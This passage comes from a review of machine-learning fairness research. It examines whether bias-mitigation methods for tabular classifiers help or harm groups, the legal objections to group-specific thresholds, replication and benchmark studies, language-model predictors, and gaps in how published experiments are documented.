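There is also some doubt about how much the unprivileged groups gained. Equalized-odds post-processing raised their average true positive rate from 60.5% to 63.1%, but their false positive rate rose more, from 22.9% to 28.7%. Chen and colleagues treat the extra false positives as a benefit, because these people receive a favourable decision they did not qualify for. That makes sense for a defendant who avoids a high-risk label, but a borrower who defaults on a loan may be worse off than if the bank had refused.

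### Why might the type of data matter?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the contrast with image models comes from training error. Their mitigated models still got 9% of the training cases wrong on average, so a fairness method could move errors from one group to another. The changes they saw in the training data carried over to the test data. This fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation of why image models behave differently.

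The difference between image and table data is probably not the whole explanation, because the studies also measured different things. Zietlow and colleagues relied mainly on accuracy, while Chen and colleagues relied mainly on selection rates. A wrong acceptance lowers accuracy but raises the selection rate. In the earlier comparison of three methods, Method C doubles the women's acceptance rate but lowers the accuracy of decisions about them by six points, so women appear to gain when selection rates are measured and to lose when accuracy is. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the measure, researchers would need to report both measures for images and for tables.

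### Mitigation for one group only

If most of the benefit goes to the unprivileged group, a developer could apply the method only to that group and leave decisions about everyone else unchanged. Chen and colleagues tried this with MirrorFair and called the result MirrorFairU. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair on the 32 single-attribute tasks, MirrorFairU gave the privileged group a higher selection rate in 19 tasks and a lower rate in one. The unprivileged group did about equally well under both. Accuracy was also similar, but precision (the share of predictions that are correct, averaged over the two classes) was lower in six tasks and higher in none.

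MirrorFairU's demographic parity gap was worse than MirrorFair's in 16 tasks and better in only one. Chen and colleagues consider this a flaw in the fairness measures, because no group is worse off than under MirrorFair. They also tried a cruder version, which kept the privileged group's decisions and lowered the other group's threshold until the selection rates matched. It was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks.

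MirrorFairU's other drawback is that it requires more favourable decisions. It raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for MirrorFair. The difference is one percentage point of all applicants. For a bank that accepts 20% of applicants, that would mean 5% more loans, although Chen and colleagues describe the difference as about 1% more resources.

When a recruiter has a fixed number of interview places, giving more to one group means giving fewer to others. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) therefore distinguishes losses that this limit makes unavoidable from losses that the mitigation method adds.

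In online advertising, fairness measures can reduce the total that groups receive. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates an advertising platform where a fairness rule could leave every group with less when competition between advertisers strongly affected the results, but not if the platform had to show as many adverts as before. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a real system, which Meta built to comply with a legal settlement. The system improved results on the settlement's measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities, a reduction the settlement did not prohibit.

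### The legal objection

MirrorFairU has to know which group each applicant belongs to and treat the groups differently, which is a serious problem under US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), forbids employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests because of race, sex, religion, colour or national origin. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) explains that Congress added the ban in 1991 to end "race-norming", the adjustment of aptitude scores by race. The ban does not cover lending, but basing a hiring product on MirrorFairU would be risky.

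Some legal scholars think the law permits more than this suggests. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that an organisation does not discriminate when it revises its process to remove an arbitrary barrier to a disadvantaged group. That defence would suit a developer who deletes a misleading input for everyone, but it is harder to apply to a system that uses different procedures for women's and men's applications.

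The legal position is also becoming less favourable to any mitigation. Banks et al. (2026) warn that the Supreme Court's "colorblind" reading of the Constitution could invalidate laws that require or even permit a response to unequal outcomes from AI. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) concludes that two aspects of the federal rules on unintentional discrimination at work violate both Title VII and the Constitution.

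### Can a loss be just?

According to Temkin, a defender of egalitarianism, Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture, though opponents of equality had long used the argument. The objection is that if equality were good in itself, blinding the sighted would be an improvement in at least one respect. In *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, Gustafsson (2020) notes that the objection is usually aimed at the view that only equality matters, and that most egalitarians also care how well off people are. They can count the equality as a gain and still say that levelling down makes things worse overall, although Gustafsson argues that the objection limits how much weight they can give equality.

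Egalitarians have an easier case when the unprivileged group gains. In the earlier employment bureau example, a model trained on the biased records gives white men more recommendations than they would get under fair treatment. Removing that excess leaves them worse off than under the old model, but the old model is a poor standard of what anyone deserves. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) offers a related defence of group measures as a check for structural injustice, not as a claim that equality is the goal. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that how widely egalitarian principles apply depends on the different ways inequality can be bad. A gap in loans that keeps women financially dependent is a different problem from an equally large gap in the adverts people see.

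This reply justifies only some losses. It does not justify missing more cancers in one group, because no patient had an unfair share of correct diagnoses. Even in hiring, it depends on whether the people who lose out had benefited from the bias. Reweighting lowered the privileged groups' average true positive rate from 70.4% to 64.6%, so if the recorded outcomes are right, some of the people rejected because of it were qualified. If the records are biased, the true positive rate cannot show whether the losses are justified, and the developer needs separate evidence of how the bias arose.

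### Which figures should a report give?

A report should give each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate under both the original model and the mitigated one. It should also give the size of each group and the number of people in it with a positive outcome, such as repaying a loan. Readers can then work out how many qualified people each model rejects and how many unqualified people it accepts, which they can't do from the rates alone. Where groups are large enough, the report should give the same figures for combinations such as older women. For repeated runs, it should also show how much the results vary.

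The report should also give the total number of favourable decisions before and after mitigation, and state whether that number could change. A bank that can make more loans has to explain why it closed the gap between men and women by refusing more men, while a bank with a fixed budget has to explain how it divided its loans.

True and false positive rates are harder to obtain once a system is in use. A bank, for example, seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. But it can always count the people it accepted, so the missing repayment data doesn't justify leaving out each group's selection rate.

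## Do reported improvements hold up when tested again?

When other researchers have tested bias mitigation methods, the results have been less encouraging than in the papers that introduced them, which usually show a method working on a handful of datasets. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods on eight prediction tasks. Fairness improved significantly in only 46% of cases, and in 25% both fairness and predictive performance got worse.

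The tasks come from five datasets (Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank and Mep), with one protected attribute at a time. The researchers counted 17 methods, but only 12 are distinct, because three can be set to optimize different measures and each setting was counted separately. They applied each method to seven models, from logistic regression to neural networks, and ran every combination 50 times with a new random split between training and test data.

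The 46% is an average over four fairness measures. The gap in selection rates narrowed in 59% of cases, the gap in true positive rates in 52%, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates in 50%. The gap in overall error rates, which few of the methods try to equalise, narrowed in only 24% of cases. Without that measure, the average would be 54%.

The 25% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts single runs, however small the change, whereas the 46% requires a statistically significant difference over 50 runs. Even if a method had no effect, fairness and performance could both get worse by chance in about a quarter of runs. The differences between methods are more informative. Both scores got worse in 12% of runs with reweighting, but in 68% with one version of calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method.

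Chen and colleagues also compared each method with a deliberately crude alternative, which replaces a random share of the original model's predictions with the most common outcome in the data. If a bank refuses most applicants, replacing every prediction would mean refusing everyone, which closes the gap between men and women but greatly reduces accuracy. A serious method should achieve the same fairness with a smaller loss of accuracy. Reweighting beat the crude alternative, or improved both fairness and accuracy, in 77% of runs, compared with 13% for the worst method.

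The results depend heavily on which fairness measure the developer targets. When the researchers set reject option classification to equalise selection rates, it worsened both accuracy and the selection-rate gap in only 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the gaps in true and false positive rates in 22.6%. The most successful method, Fairway, removes ambiguous training records and then searches for a model that balances accuracy and fairness. It gave the best trade-off in only 30% of the comparisons, counting ties.

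In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018; presented at a conference in 2019) tested four mitigation methods on five datasets, using ten random splits of each. The same method's fairness scores on the same dataset varied widely from split to split. On the Adult dataset, one method had perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness between the sexes, but its p%-rule varied so much that the researchers thought it might be a poor choice. Their smallest dataset covers 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam. Holding out a third of them for testing leaves a test set of about 39 people, so a single different prediction changes accuracy by about two and a half percentage points.

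Friedler and colleagues found that data preparation also affects results. With a certain type of classifier, one method was consistently more accurate when race had two categories instead of several. They advised researchers to report results for several random splits of the data and more than one reasonable way of preparing it.

### Would another sample give the same decision?

Results vary between splits partly because a model depends on which people happened to be in its training data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a four-step procedure to measure how much this matters for each person.

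1. Set some people aside for testing.
2. Draw a new training set at random from everyone else, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
3. Train a model on it, then repeat until there are 101 models.
4. Ask every model for a prediction about each test person, and count the votes.

They call the resulting measure self-consistency. It is the probability that two models from the same training procedure, each trained on a different sample, agree about a given person:

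SC = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1))

Of B models, B0 predict one outcome and B1 predict the other. There are B(B − 1) ways to pick one model and then a second, and their predictions differ in 2·B0·B1 of them.

Suppose 51 models predict that a defendant will reoffend and 50 predict the opposite. Of the 10,100 possible ordered pairs of models, 5,100 disagree, so self-consistency is 0.495, about the same as a coin toss. If the split is 91 to 10, only 1,820 pairs disagree, and self-consistency is 0.82. A score below 0.7 means at least 19 of the 101 models predicted the minority outcome.

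With random forests, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had consistency scores below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was close to a coin toss. Predictions were much more consistent on the Adult dataset, where most people scored above 0.9, although predictions about men were less consistent than those about women.

Long and colleagues had measured a related kind of variation by changing only the random seed. Cooper and colleagues changed the training data and held other sources of randomness fixed as far as they could, so their figures reflect how much a decision about one person depends on which other people are in the data. Self-consistency doesn't measure accuracy, so all 101 models can make the same wrong prediction about someone and still score perfectly.

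This variation can also make a mitigation method look better than it is. If the original model had a large gap between men and women by chance, retraining it without any mitigation would probably have shrunk the gap too.

### Are the benchmarks already close to fair?

Cooper and colleagues argue, more radically, that most standard benchmarks are close to fair before any mitigation, so many published methods solve a problem that hardly exists in the data used to test them.

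They reached this conclusion while trying to make decisions less arbitrary. Their method takes a majority vote of the 101 models but makes no prediction if self-consistency is below a chosen level. At 0.75, the level in their main examples, this happens whenever 15 or more models differ from the majority. A second version replaces each of the 101 models with a combination of many models. This makes the votes more stable, so the method withholds predictions less often.

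The table shows the gaps in error rates, in percentage points, for three datasets. The third covers mortgage applications in New York in 2017.

| Dataset, groups and measure | Average of single models | Vote, declining unclear cases | Vote of combined models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, white and non-white, false positives | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Adult, women and men, false negatives | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
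| Mortgages, Hispanic and other, false negatives | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Adult is one of two exceptions that the researchers acknowledge. In the other two rows, the gap is small before voting, and voting does little to reduce it. So the claim rests mainly on averaging. Individual models had very different error rates for the two groups, and although these differences largely cancelled out over many models, a bank that uses only one model could still have a large gap.

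The claim also depends on which fairness measure is used. A model can have equal error rates across groups and still be far from demographic parity, as in the earlier example of the flawless lending model.

Another condition is that someone else decides the cases the system declines. With random forests, almost half of the COMPAS defendants would fall below the 0.75 threshold, and the fairness score covers only the rest. Declining may still be sensible, since on Adult the models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people set aside, compared with 17% of everyone. But the hardest cases then go to a judge or loan officer whose fairness nobody has measured.

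The choice of inputs seems to matter even more. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the same racial gap on COMPAS, the difference in how often a model wrongly labels people who did not reoffend. For unmitigated models, the gap was 23.6 points, more than ten times the figure in the table. This was an average over four types of model and three random splits, so averaging doesn't always make the gap disappear. One likely reason the results differ is that Cooper and colleagues kept race out of the training data. Li and colleagues evidently left it in, since two of the methods they tested work by altering that input.

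The published rates may also understate the gaps. Cooper and colleagues define the false negative rate in the usual way, as the share of people in the positive class whom a model misclassifies. On the Adult dataset, they report rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, which are surprisingly low for models with an overall error rate of 17%. By comparison, the accuracy and recall that Li and colleagues report imply that unmitigated models on Adult miss about 39% of high earners.

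The figures would be consistent if 5.3% and 11.6% were shares of all women and all men. Chen and colleagues report that 11% of the women and 31% of the men in the Adult dataset have high incomes, so the models would miss about 48% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. The gap would then be about 11 points rather than 6.3, and it would disadvantage women instead of men. Li and colleagues found a similar gap of 9.6 points.

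The finding that predictions for many individuals are unstable still stands, because it doesn't depend on error rates. The claim that most benchmarks are close to fair is much less secure. It holds for certain inputs and one family of measures, when results are averaged over many models.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

Repeating an experiment doesn't fix a flawed comparison. Suppose a new method reaches 82% accuracy with a 5-point gap in error rates between men and women, while group-specific thresholds reach 79% with no gap. The new method may be more accurate partly because its developers started from a better model. It also leaves a gap, and narrowing a gap usually reduces accuracy less than closing it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that these two differences have distorted many comparisons with the threshold method.

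They deal with the first problem by "unprocessing" the mitigated model. They keep its scores, drop the fairness requirement, and choose the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors. This shows how accurate the scores could be without mitigation. In the example, the new method's scores might reach 84% accuracy and the older model's 81%, in which case the three-point advantage would not come from how either method handles fairness.

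To address the second problem, they wrote a procedure that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap. Popular software had only offered thresholds for a gap of zero. They can now apply thresholds to the new method's own scores, allow the same 5-point gap, and check whether accuracy still falls short of 82%.

The result is partly guaranteed. If a method accepts everyone above one cutoff, that cutoff is also an option in the threshold procedure, so the procedure cannot do worse than that method on the data used to choose the thresholds. The experiment was needed to test whether a single model could match every other model at every size of gap on new data.

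Cruz and Hardt used five tasks from the American Community Survey, each with four racial groups and between 0.6 and 2.3 million people. For each task, they trained 1,000 models with varied settings, some with mitigation and some without. They unprocessed all 1,000, picked the most accurate, and adjusted its thresholds to allow larger or smaller gaps between groups. They repeated this with two racial groups and on a separate health survey, training 11,000 models in total. In every case, the most accurate model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

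Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that post-processing for equalized odds gave the best trade-off in only 4% of comparisons. But the version they tested aims for exact equality by randomly changing finished decisions, so we can't infer much from its poor results about well-chosen thresholds that permit a small gap.

In three of the five survey tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from one of the other mitigation methods, so that method had produced better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain this, since one of the methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

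The study tested five mitigation methods, which did not include adversarial training. Hardt co-invented the threshold method, a possible conflict of interest, but the code and results are public. The experiments cover only tabular data and gaps in error rates, so they don't show that thresholds are the best way to achieve demographic parity. Two methods that tie on accuracy and error rates may also have different change sets.

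The size of the original gap also depended on how many groups the researchers compared. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points across four racial groups but 16 between white and black people. A developer who merges small groups can therefore report a much smaller original gap without changing the model.

An organisation that cannot legally use group-specific thresholds can still use the result to see how much accuracy it loses by choosing a method that doesn't need each new applicant's race or sex.

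### More datasets

Testing on the usual handful of datasets may also give a misleading picture of which methods work. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS and German Credit because of known problems with the data. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, instead assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with software that prepares them consistently. Combining the datasets with different protected attributes gave 136 scenarios. They ran seven mitigation methods and an unmitigated logistic regression five times on each scenario, producing 5,440 models.

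Many of the scores moved by no more than 0.01, so the methods often had almost no effect. Where fairness improved by more than that, accuracy often fell. The ranking of methods changed between scenarios. Learning Fair Representations was among the methods that tended to rank well, but it sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

The choice of datasets could determine whether a method ever looked good. Three of the seven methods never came first on equalized odds on the three usual datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit), but each came first on at least one dataset in the full collection. Someone who had tested only on the usual datasets might have abandoned these methods.

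Simson and colleagues then tried to predict where a method would work from the properties of the data. How well every method worked depended on how easily the other columns reveal the protected attribute. Differences between groups in the rate of favourable outcomes mattered a great deal for some methods and very little for others. These findings are more useful to a bank than an overall ranking, because the bank can check both properties in its own records before choosing a method.

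FairGround's 44 datasets are less varied than one might expect. Ten are large and small versions of five American census tasks, four are versions of German Credit, and nearly 60% of the 44 come from the United States. The experiment also cannot show whether thresholds are as good as Cruz and Hardt found, because it did not equalise the base models or the permitted gaps. It is unclear which post-processing method the researchers ran, because their list of methods includes group-specific thresholds but a table of results has calibrated equalized odds instead.

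### Do language models do better?

Large language models can also make such predictions. The developer writes out a person's record as text, adds some examples with known outcomes, and asks for a prediction. To reduce bias, the developer changes the examples, perhaps by including equal numbers of men and women. Li and colleagues compared eight such strategies with eight traditional methods on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of credit card clients. Their team included Zhenpeng Chen and Jie Zhang, who also worked on the 2022 comparison.

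With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 16 examples per request, the language-model strategies averaged about 69% accuracy. The traditional methods averaged about 76%, and their gaps between groups were roughly half as large. The traditional methods were better on average, but not every one was better, although Li and colleagues describe them as consistently better. On COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, a balanced set of examples gave a selection-rate gap of 1.5 points at 64% accuracy. None of the traditional methods got below 4 points, and adversarial training widened the gap from 28.4 points to 34.8.

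The researchers repeated part of the test on Adult with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The traditional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Newer models might do better, since none of these four is among the strongest of late 2026. Training a language model on the full dataset instead of showing it 16 examples helped a good deal, but it produced no significant gain in fairness over the traditional methods and improved predictive performance in 37.5% of the comparisons.

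Earlier studies of language models had reported better results. Li and colleagues noticed that those studies used test sets with equal proportions of each group and each outcome. They compared balanced and random samples from the Adult dataset, with 512 people in each sample. Moving from a balanced sample to a random one increased the average selection-rate gap by 138%, the gap in true positive rates by 50%, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates by 36%.

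The selection-rate gap is very sensitive to the proportion of men and women in the sample who are high earners. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 80% of high earners and 10% of low earners, whatever their sex. With the real proportions of high earners in Adult, it selects about 32% of men and 18% of women, a gap of 14 points. In a sample where half of each sex are high earners, the same model selects 45% of both, and the gap is zero.

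That explanation doesn't apply to the other two measures, because true and false positive rates don't depend on how many high earners the sample contains. The small number of high-earning women is a more likely cause. A random sample of 512 people from Adult includes only about 19 of them, so their true positive rate can vary widely by chance. The researchers ignore the sign of each gap, so chance variation tends to increase the average gap. Balanced samples did make the language models look fairer on selection rates, but the random samples probably exaggerated their gaps in error rates.

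### From benchmarks to real decisions

Controlled tests are a good way to show that a general claim is false. If a method helps on the Adult dataset but fails on half of the others, its developers cannot describe it as a reliable way to reduce bias. Tests can also separate the effect of mitigation from the effects of a better base model or a lucky split of the data, which is very hard to do in a working system. They are also quick to repeat. Cooper and colleagues trained several million models in about ten hours of computing, so computing time is rarely a good reason to publish a single run on data of this size.

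These results are much weaker evidence that a method will work in a particular bank. Chen and colleagues wanted to test deployed systems but could not, because organisations seldom release the code or data for software that makes sensitive decisions. They used common types of model instead. According to a UK government report they cite, most banks rely on logistic regression and random forests for uses such as credit scoring. The models are therefore realistic, but the data may not be, and researchers often leave out how they prepared it, which makes it harder to judge whether a result would carry over.

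A benchmark also treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so if the records are biased, the same bias will affect every split, even if the test is run on 50 of them. It doesn't account for loan officers who override scores or applicants who stop applying after a refusal. Simson and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against a benchmarking culture that reduces fairness to a set of numbers.

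Even as tests of prediction, these experiments are easier than real use because their training and test data come from the same source and period, with the same mix of people. A bank trains a model on past applicants and then applies it to future ones, whose incomes, debts and reasons for borrowing may differ. The bank could run a more realistic test by training on one year's applications and testing on the next year's.

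## What do published studies fail to document?

To repeat a fairness experiment, a reader needs to know what the model predicted, which columns of the data it used and which groups the researchers compared. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, looked for this information in 142 publications on fair classification with tabular data. For half of the experiments that involved prediction, they could not clearly tell which columns the model had used.

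Simson and colleagues counted each use of a dataset in a publication as one experiment, which gave 280 experiments on 36 datasets. Simson and two research assistants read each publication, its appendices and any source code, and searched the web for code if the publication did not link to it. They then graded 262 prediction experiments on each kind of information, giving "yes" if it was present, "guessable" if someone familiar with the dataset could make a reasonable guess, and "no" if there was too little information to guess.

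| Information | Experiments where it was missing or unclear | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs | 132 of 262 | 50% |
| Predicted outcome | 41 of 262 | 16% |
| Protected attribute | 23 of 262 | 9% |
| Source code for the experiment | 172 of 280 | 61% |

The figure for inputs falls to 37% without the 34 experiments where an expert could have guessed the inputs. The figure for code is strict, because the researchers did not count code that failed to match the published analysis. Some authors had released a program for their new method but not the one that ran their experiments, so readers could use the method but could not check the scores. Only one person seems to have classified each experiment, with Simson checking a subset, so the exact shares are a little uncertain.

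The publications date from 2014 to June 2021, so these figures may not describe current practice. Simson and colleagues also examined papers published at two conferences in 2023. Adult was still the most popular dataset, although its share of experiments had fallen from 30% to 20%. They conclude that data practices have largely stayed the same, but the 2023 check covered only which datasets and protected attributes researchers used, so documentation may have improved or worsened since 2021.

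A well-documented experiment can still be wrong. Ten of the 22 publications that used the German Credit dataset report taking people's sex from a column that doesn't contain enough information to determine it. Others could spot the mistake because the publications described this step.

### Small groups in the COMPAS data

The COMPAS dataset has six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Of the 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough information to determine how they had handled these categories. Only one kept all six, while 38 dropped some groups and 20 merged them. In 53 of the 59, just two groups remained. The most common choice was to keep only black and white defendants.

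If researchers drop a group, readers learn nothing about how a mitigation method affects it. Merging groups is harder to notice because everyone stays in the data. Suppose a model wrongly labels as high-risk 40% of the black defendants who do not reoffend, 20% of the white ones and 50% of the Hispanic ones, and the data contain four times as many white as Hispanic defendants. If a study merges the white and Hispanic groups, their combined rate is 26%. The reported gap is then 14 points in favor of the merged group, even though that group includes the Hispanic defendants, who have the highest error rate.

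Leaving out small groups is defensible because error rates for a few dozen people are very unstable and many mitigation methods were built for two groups. Simson and colleagues accept that the instability has no easy fix. They recommend reporting the rates for small groups with a measure of uncertainty, and at the very least stating which groups the analysis leaves out. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) makes the more basic objection that researchers often adopt racial categories without asking whether they suit the question.

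Even critics of this habit find it hard to avoid. All three researchers who wrote the survey later worked on FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets. Its software documents each preparation step, but when it converts a dataset to two-valued columns, by default it merges the values of a protected attribute into a majority and a minority. Simson and colleagues used the default settings when they compared seven methods, so that every method could run on the same data. Unlike with most of the COMPAS papers, readers can look up the setting and change it.

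None of the 36 datasets in the survey recorded religion. Three recorded a disability or health condition, but no experiment used it as a protected attribute.

### Seven versions of the Bank data

Nine publications in the survey used the Bank marketing dataset in seven different ways. They differ in the version of the file, the protected attribute (age, job or marital status) and the boundaries between age groups. One scheme puts clients from 25 to 59 in one group and everyone younger or older in the other. Comparing those two groups would not reveal whether a model favoured pensioners over students.

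Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven versions, using ten random splits. They ranked the models by F1 score, a performance measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, and again by fairness. They call their fairness measure "equalized odds difference", but their formula compares only true positive rates.

They then compared the rankings from different versions using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no overall relationship between them. The average correlation was 0.75 for performance and 0.04 for fairness.

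If a developer picks the top-ranked of the 13 models from one publication but prepares the data as another publication did, the chosen model would rank second or third on average with a correlation of 0.75. With a correlation of 0.04, it would rank about seventh, no better than a model picked at random. In one run, the second-fairest model under one version was the second-least fair under another.

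The 0.04 figure probably overstates the effect of data preparation alone, because some of the seven versions have different protected attributes. A model that treats age groups equally won't necessarily treat married and single clients equally. Chance also changes a ranking more easily when the models have similar scores, and the fairness scores within a version typically spanned 0.10, compared with 0.20 for performance. It would help to know how well two fairness rankings agree when only the random splits change.

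Rankings based on demographic parity were more stable. A true positive rate varies more by chance than a selection rate because it uses only the clients who opened a deposit, rather than everyone in the test data. None of the 13 models included bias mitigation, but fairness rankings were also unstable when the researchers repeated the test with the methods from Friedler and colleagues' benchmark.

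### What published code can reveal

Friedler and colleagues had published the code for that benchmark, so others could check it. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) did so in *FairPrep* and found several problems.

- The program tried different settings for the mitigation methods on the test data and kept the best, which tends to make the scores too good.
- It tuned the mitigation methods but left the ordinary models at their default settings.
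- It deleted every record with a missing value.
- It did not fix the random seeds used to split the data, and Schelter and colleagues could not directly reproduce the published results.

Schelter and colleagues built FairPrep, a program that withholds the test data until the developer has chosen a model, and used it to see how much some of these choices mattered. On German Credit, tuning the ordinary models often raised accuracy and made fairness scores vary less between random splits. They suggest that untuned models could account for much of the variation that Friedler and colleagues had reported. This is plausible, but they tested it on a single dataset of 1,000 people, and tuning did not help in every case.

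Deleting incomplete records from the Adult dataset could have distorted comparisons between racial groups. In the version that Schelter and colleagues used, about 7% of records are incomplete, and the person's native country is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Only 14% of the people with incomplete records have a high income, compared with 24% of the rest. When Schelter and colleagues filled in the missing values instead, the p%-rule did not change significantly. This test was needed to show that the deletion was harmless. Readers have no matching code with which to run such a test for 61% of the experiments in the later survey.

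### Reporting one result out of many

If researchers do not document their choices, readers cannot tell how many other results the researchers could have published. A researcher might compare men and women on several fairness measures, repeat the comparison for age and race, and prepare the data in two or three ways. If the paper reports only the combination in which mitigation worked best, readers will expect too much of the method. The researcher need not intend to mislead anyone, because each choice may seem sensible at the time.

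Running more statistical tests raises the chance of a false positive, which statisticians call the multiple-comparisons problem. When there is no real difference, a test at the usual 5% level still produces a significant result about one time in 20. With 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) simulated 100 people and randomly assigned each of them 1,000 attributes. Some attributes showed gaps between groups even though no bias was built into the data. They use "fairness hacking" to mean deliberately exploiting the freedom to choose which results to report. A company may do this to show no gap, and its critics may do it to show one.

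Statistical corrections can reduce false alarms when someone tests many groups. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Meding and Hagendorff applied it to a US survey of medical spending with 134 yes-or-no attributes. The true positive rates of two racial groups differed by 12.1 points, a significant difference with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 23.8 points. After correction, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4 points, and the difference was no longer significant. The correction doesn't prevent false reassurance, though, because an interval that includes a gap of 33 points is hardly evidence of equal treatment.

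The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which makes real gaps harder to detect when there are many groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an auditor flags.

Such corrections cannot settle which fairness measure to use. A model can satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity no matter how much data there is. Meding and Hagendorff therefore recommend that researchers choose and justify their measures and protected attributes before they see the results, ideally by registering them publicly. They are wary of reporting every measure because measures can contradict one another.

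A better auditing tool does not guarantee complete reporting. *FairTree* (2026) presents a method for finding groups that a model treats differently, and warns that users could hide unfairness by reporting its results selectively.

### Multiverse analysis

One remedy is to publish the results for every reasonable choice instead of just one. Psychologists introduced this approach, called multiverse analysis, in 2016 because their field had trouble reproducing published findings. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) adapted it to fairness. The procedure has four steps.

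1. List the decisions that go into building and evaluating the model, including those that people usually make without thinking, such as how to group ages.
2. List the plausible options for each decision.
3. Run the analysis for every combination of options.
4. Report the full spread of results, and work out which decisions account for most of it.

They tried this on a task that uses American Community Survey data to predict whether low-income people under 65 have public health insurance. The protected attribute was race. They considered nine design decisions, including the type of model, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, and the cutoff for a positive prediction. Each decision had two to five options, which made 61,440 combinations.

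The fairness score was the widest gap between any two racial groups in either true positive or false positive rates, where 0 means no gap and 1 the largest possible. Across the 61,440 combinations, scores ranged from 0 to 1, and models with similar F1 scores could have very different fairness scores. The most important decision was how to divide the data into training and test sets, which few people would think of as a fairness decision. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation by itself, and its interaction with the cutoff accounted for another 31%.

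Simson and colleagues then evaluated every model in 28 ways. They varied which racial groups they compared, whether they left some groups out, and whether they used all the test data or only part of it, such as one city. This produced 1,720,320 scores. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart, even though the model and its predictions had not changed.

This range is wider than the range of reasonable disagreement because some of the 28 evaluations are hard to defend. The researchers strongly discourage leaving groups out, for example. They included such options because people use them in practice, so the range shows what someone could publish.

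Very small groups probably explain much of the rest. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data. If the test data include only one insured person from that group, the group's true positive rate must be either 0% or 100%. Because the score depends on the widest gap between any two groups, the prediction for that one person could move it from near 0 to near 1. Reporting group sizes and confidence intervals would let readers distinguish such a score from one that reflects a large gap affecting thousands of people.

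The study covers one prediction task and 12 decisions, so its ranking of decisions may not hold elsewhere. However, the method may not require much computation. A random 1% of the combinations, about 600, was enough to identify the most important decisions almost perfectly, though not to rank the minor ones. Evaluating a finished model in 28 ways requires no retraining.

According to *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), researchers often try to identify which decisions matter by using a regression that assumes each decision has a separate effect. In the health insurance study, such a regression would have missed the interaction between the data split and the cutoff.

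The same approach could check a claim about a mitigation method, though the study did not test any. A bank might have two ways of handling missing incomes, three ways of grouping ages and four ways of splitting its data, which make 24 combinations. It would compare the original model with the mitigated model under each. If the gap between age groups narrowed in 22 of the 24, the claim would be fairly robust, but if it narrowed in 13, reporting only one of those 13 would be misleading. The bank can still follow Meding and Hagendorff's advice by choosing its fairness measure first and varying only the other decisions.

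A multiverse analysis also requires someone to decide which options are reasonable, and that person could leave out the awkward ones. Simson and colleagues warn against using the method to search for the best score. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a paper on social science, notes that other researchers usually run these analyses after a study is published, when the result can seem like a final verdict on it. It recommends that the original authors run their own, preferably following a preregistered plan.

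### Studies that do not mention fairness

Many applied studies report no fairness scores. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 studies that trained models for purposes such as tracking infectious disease and predicting mental health problems. Of these, 28 (80%) mentioned neither fairness-related harms nor any way of reducing them. The other seven (20%) named techniques that can reduce bias but did not test whether these made the model fairer.

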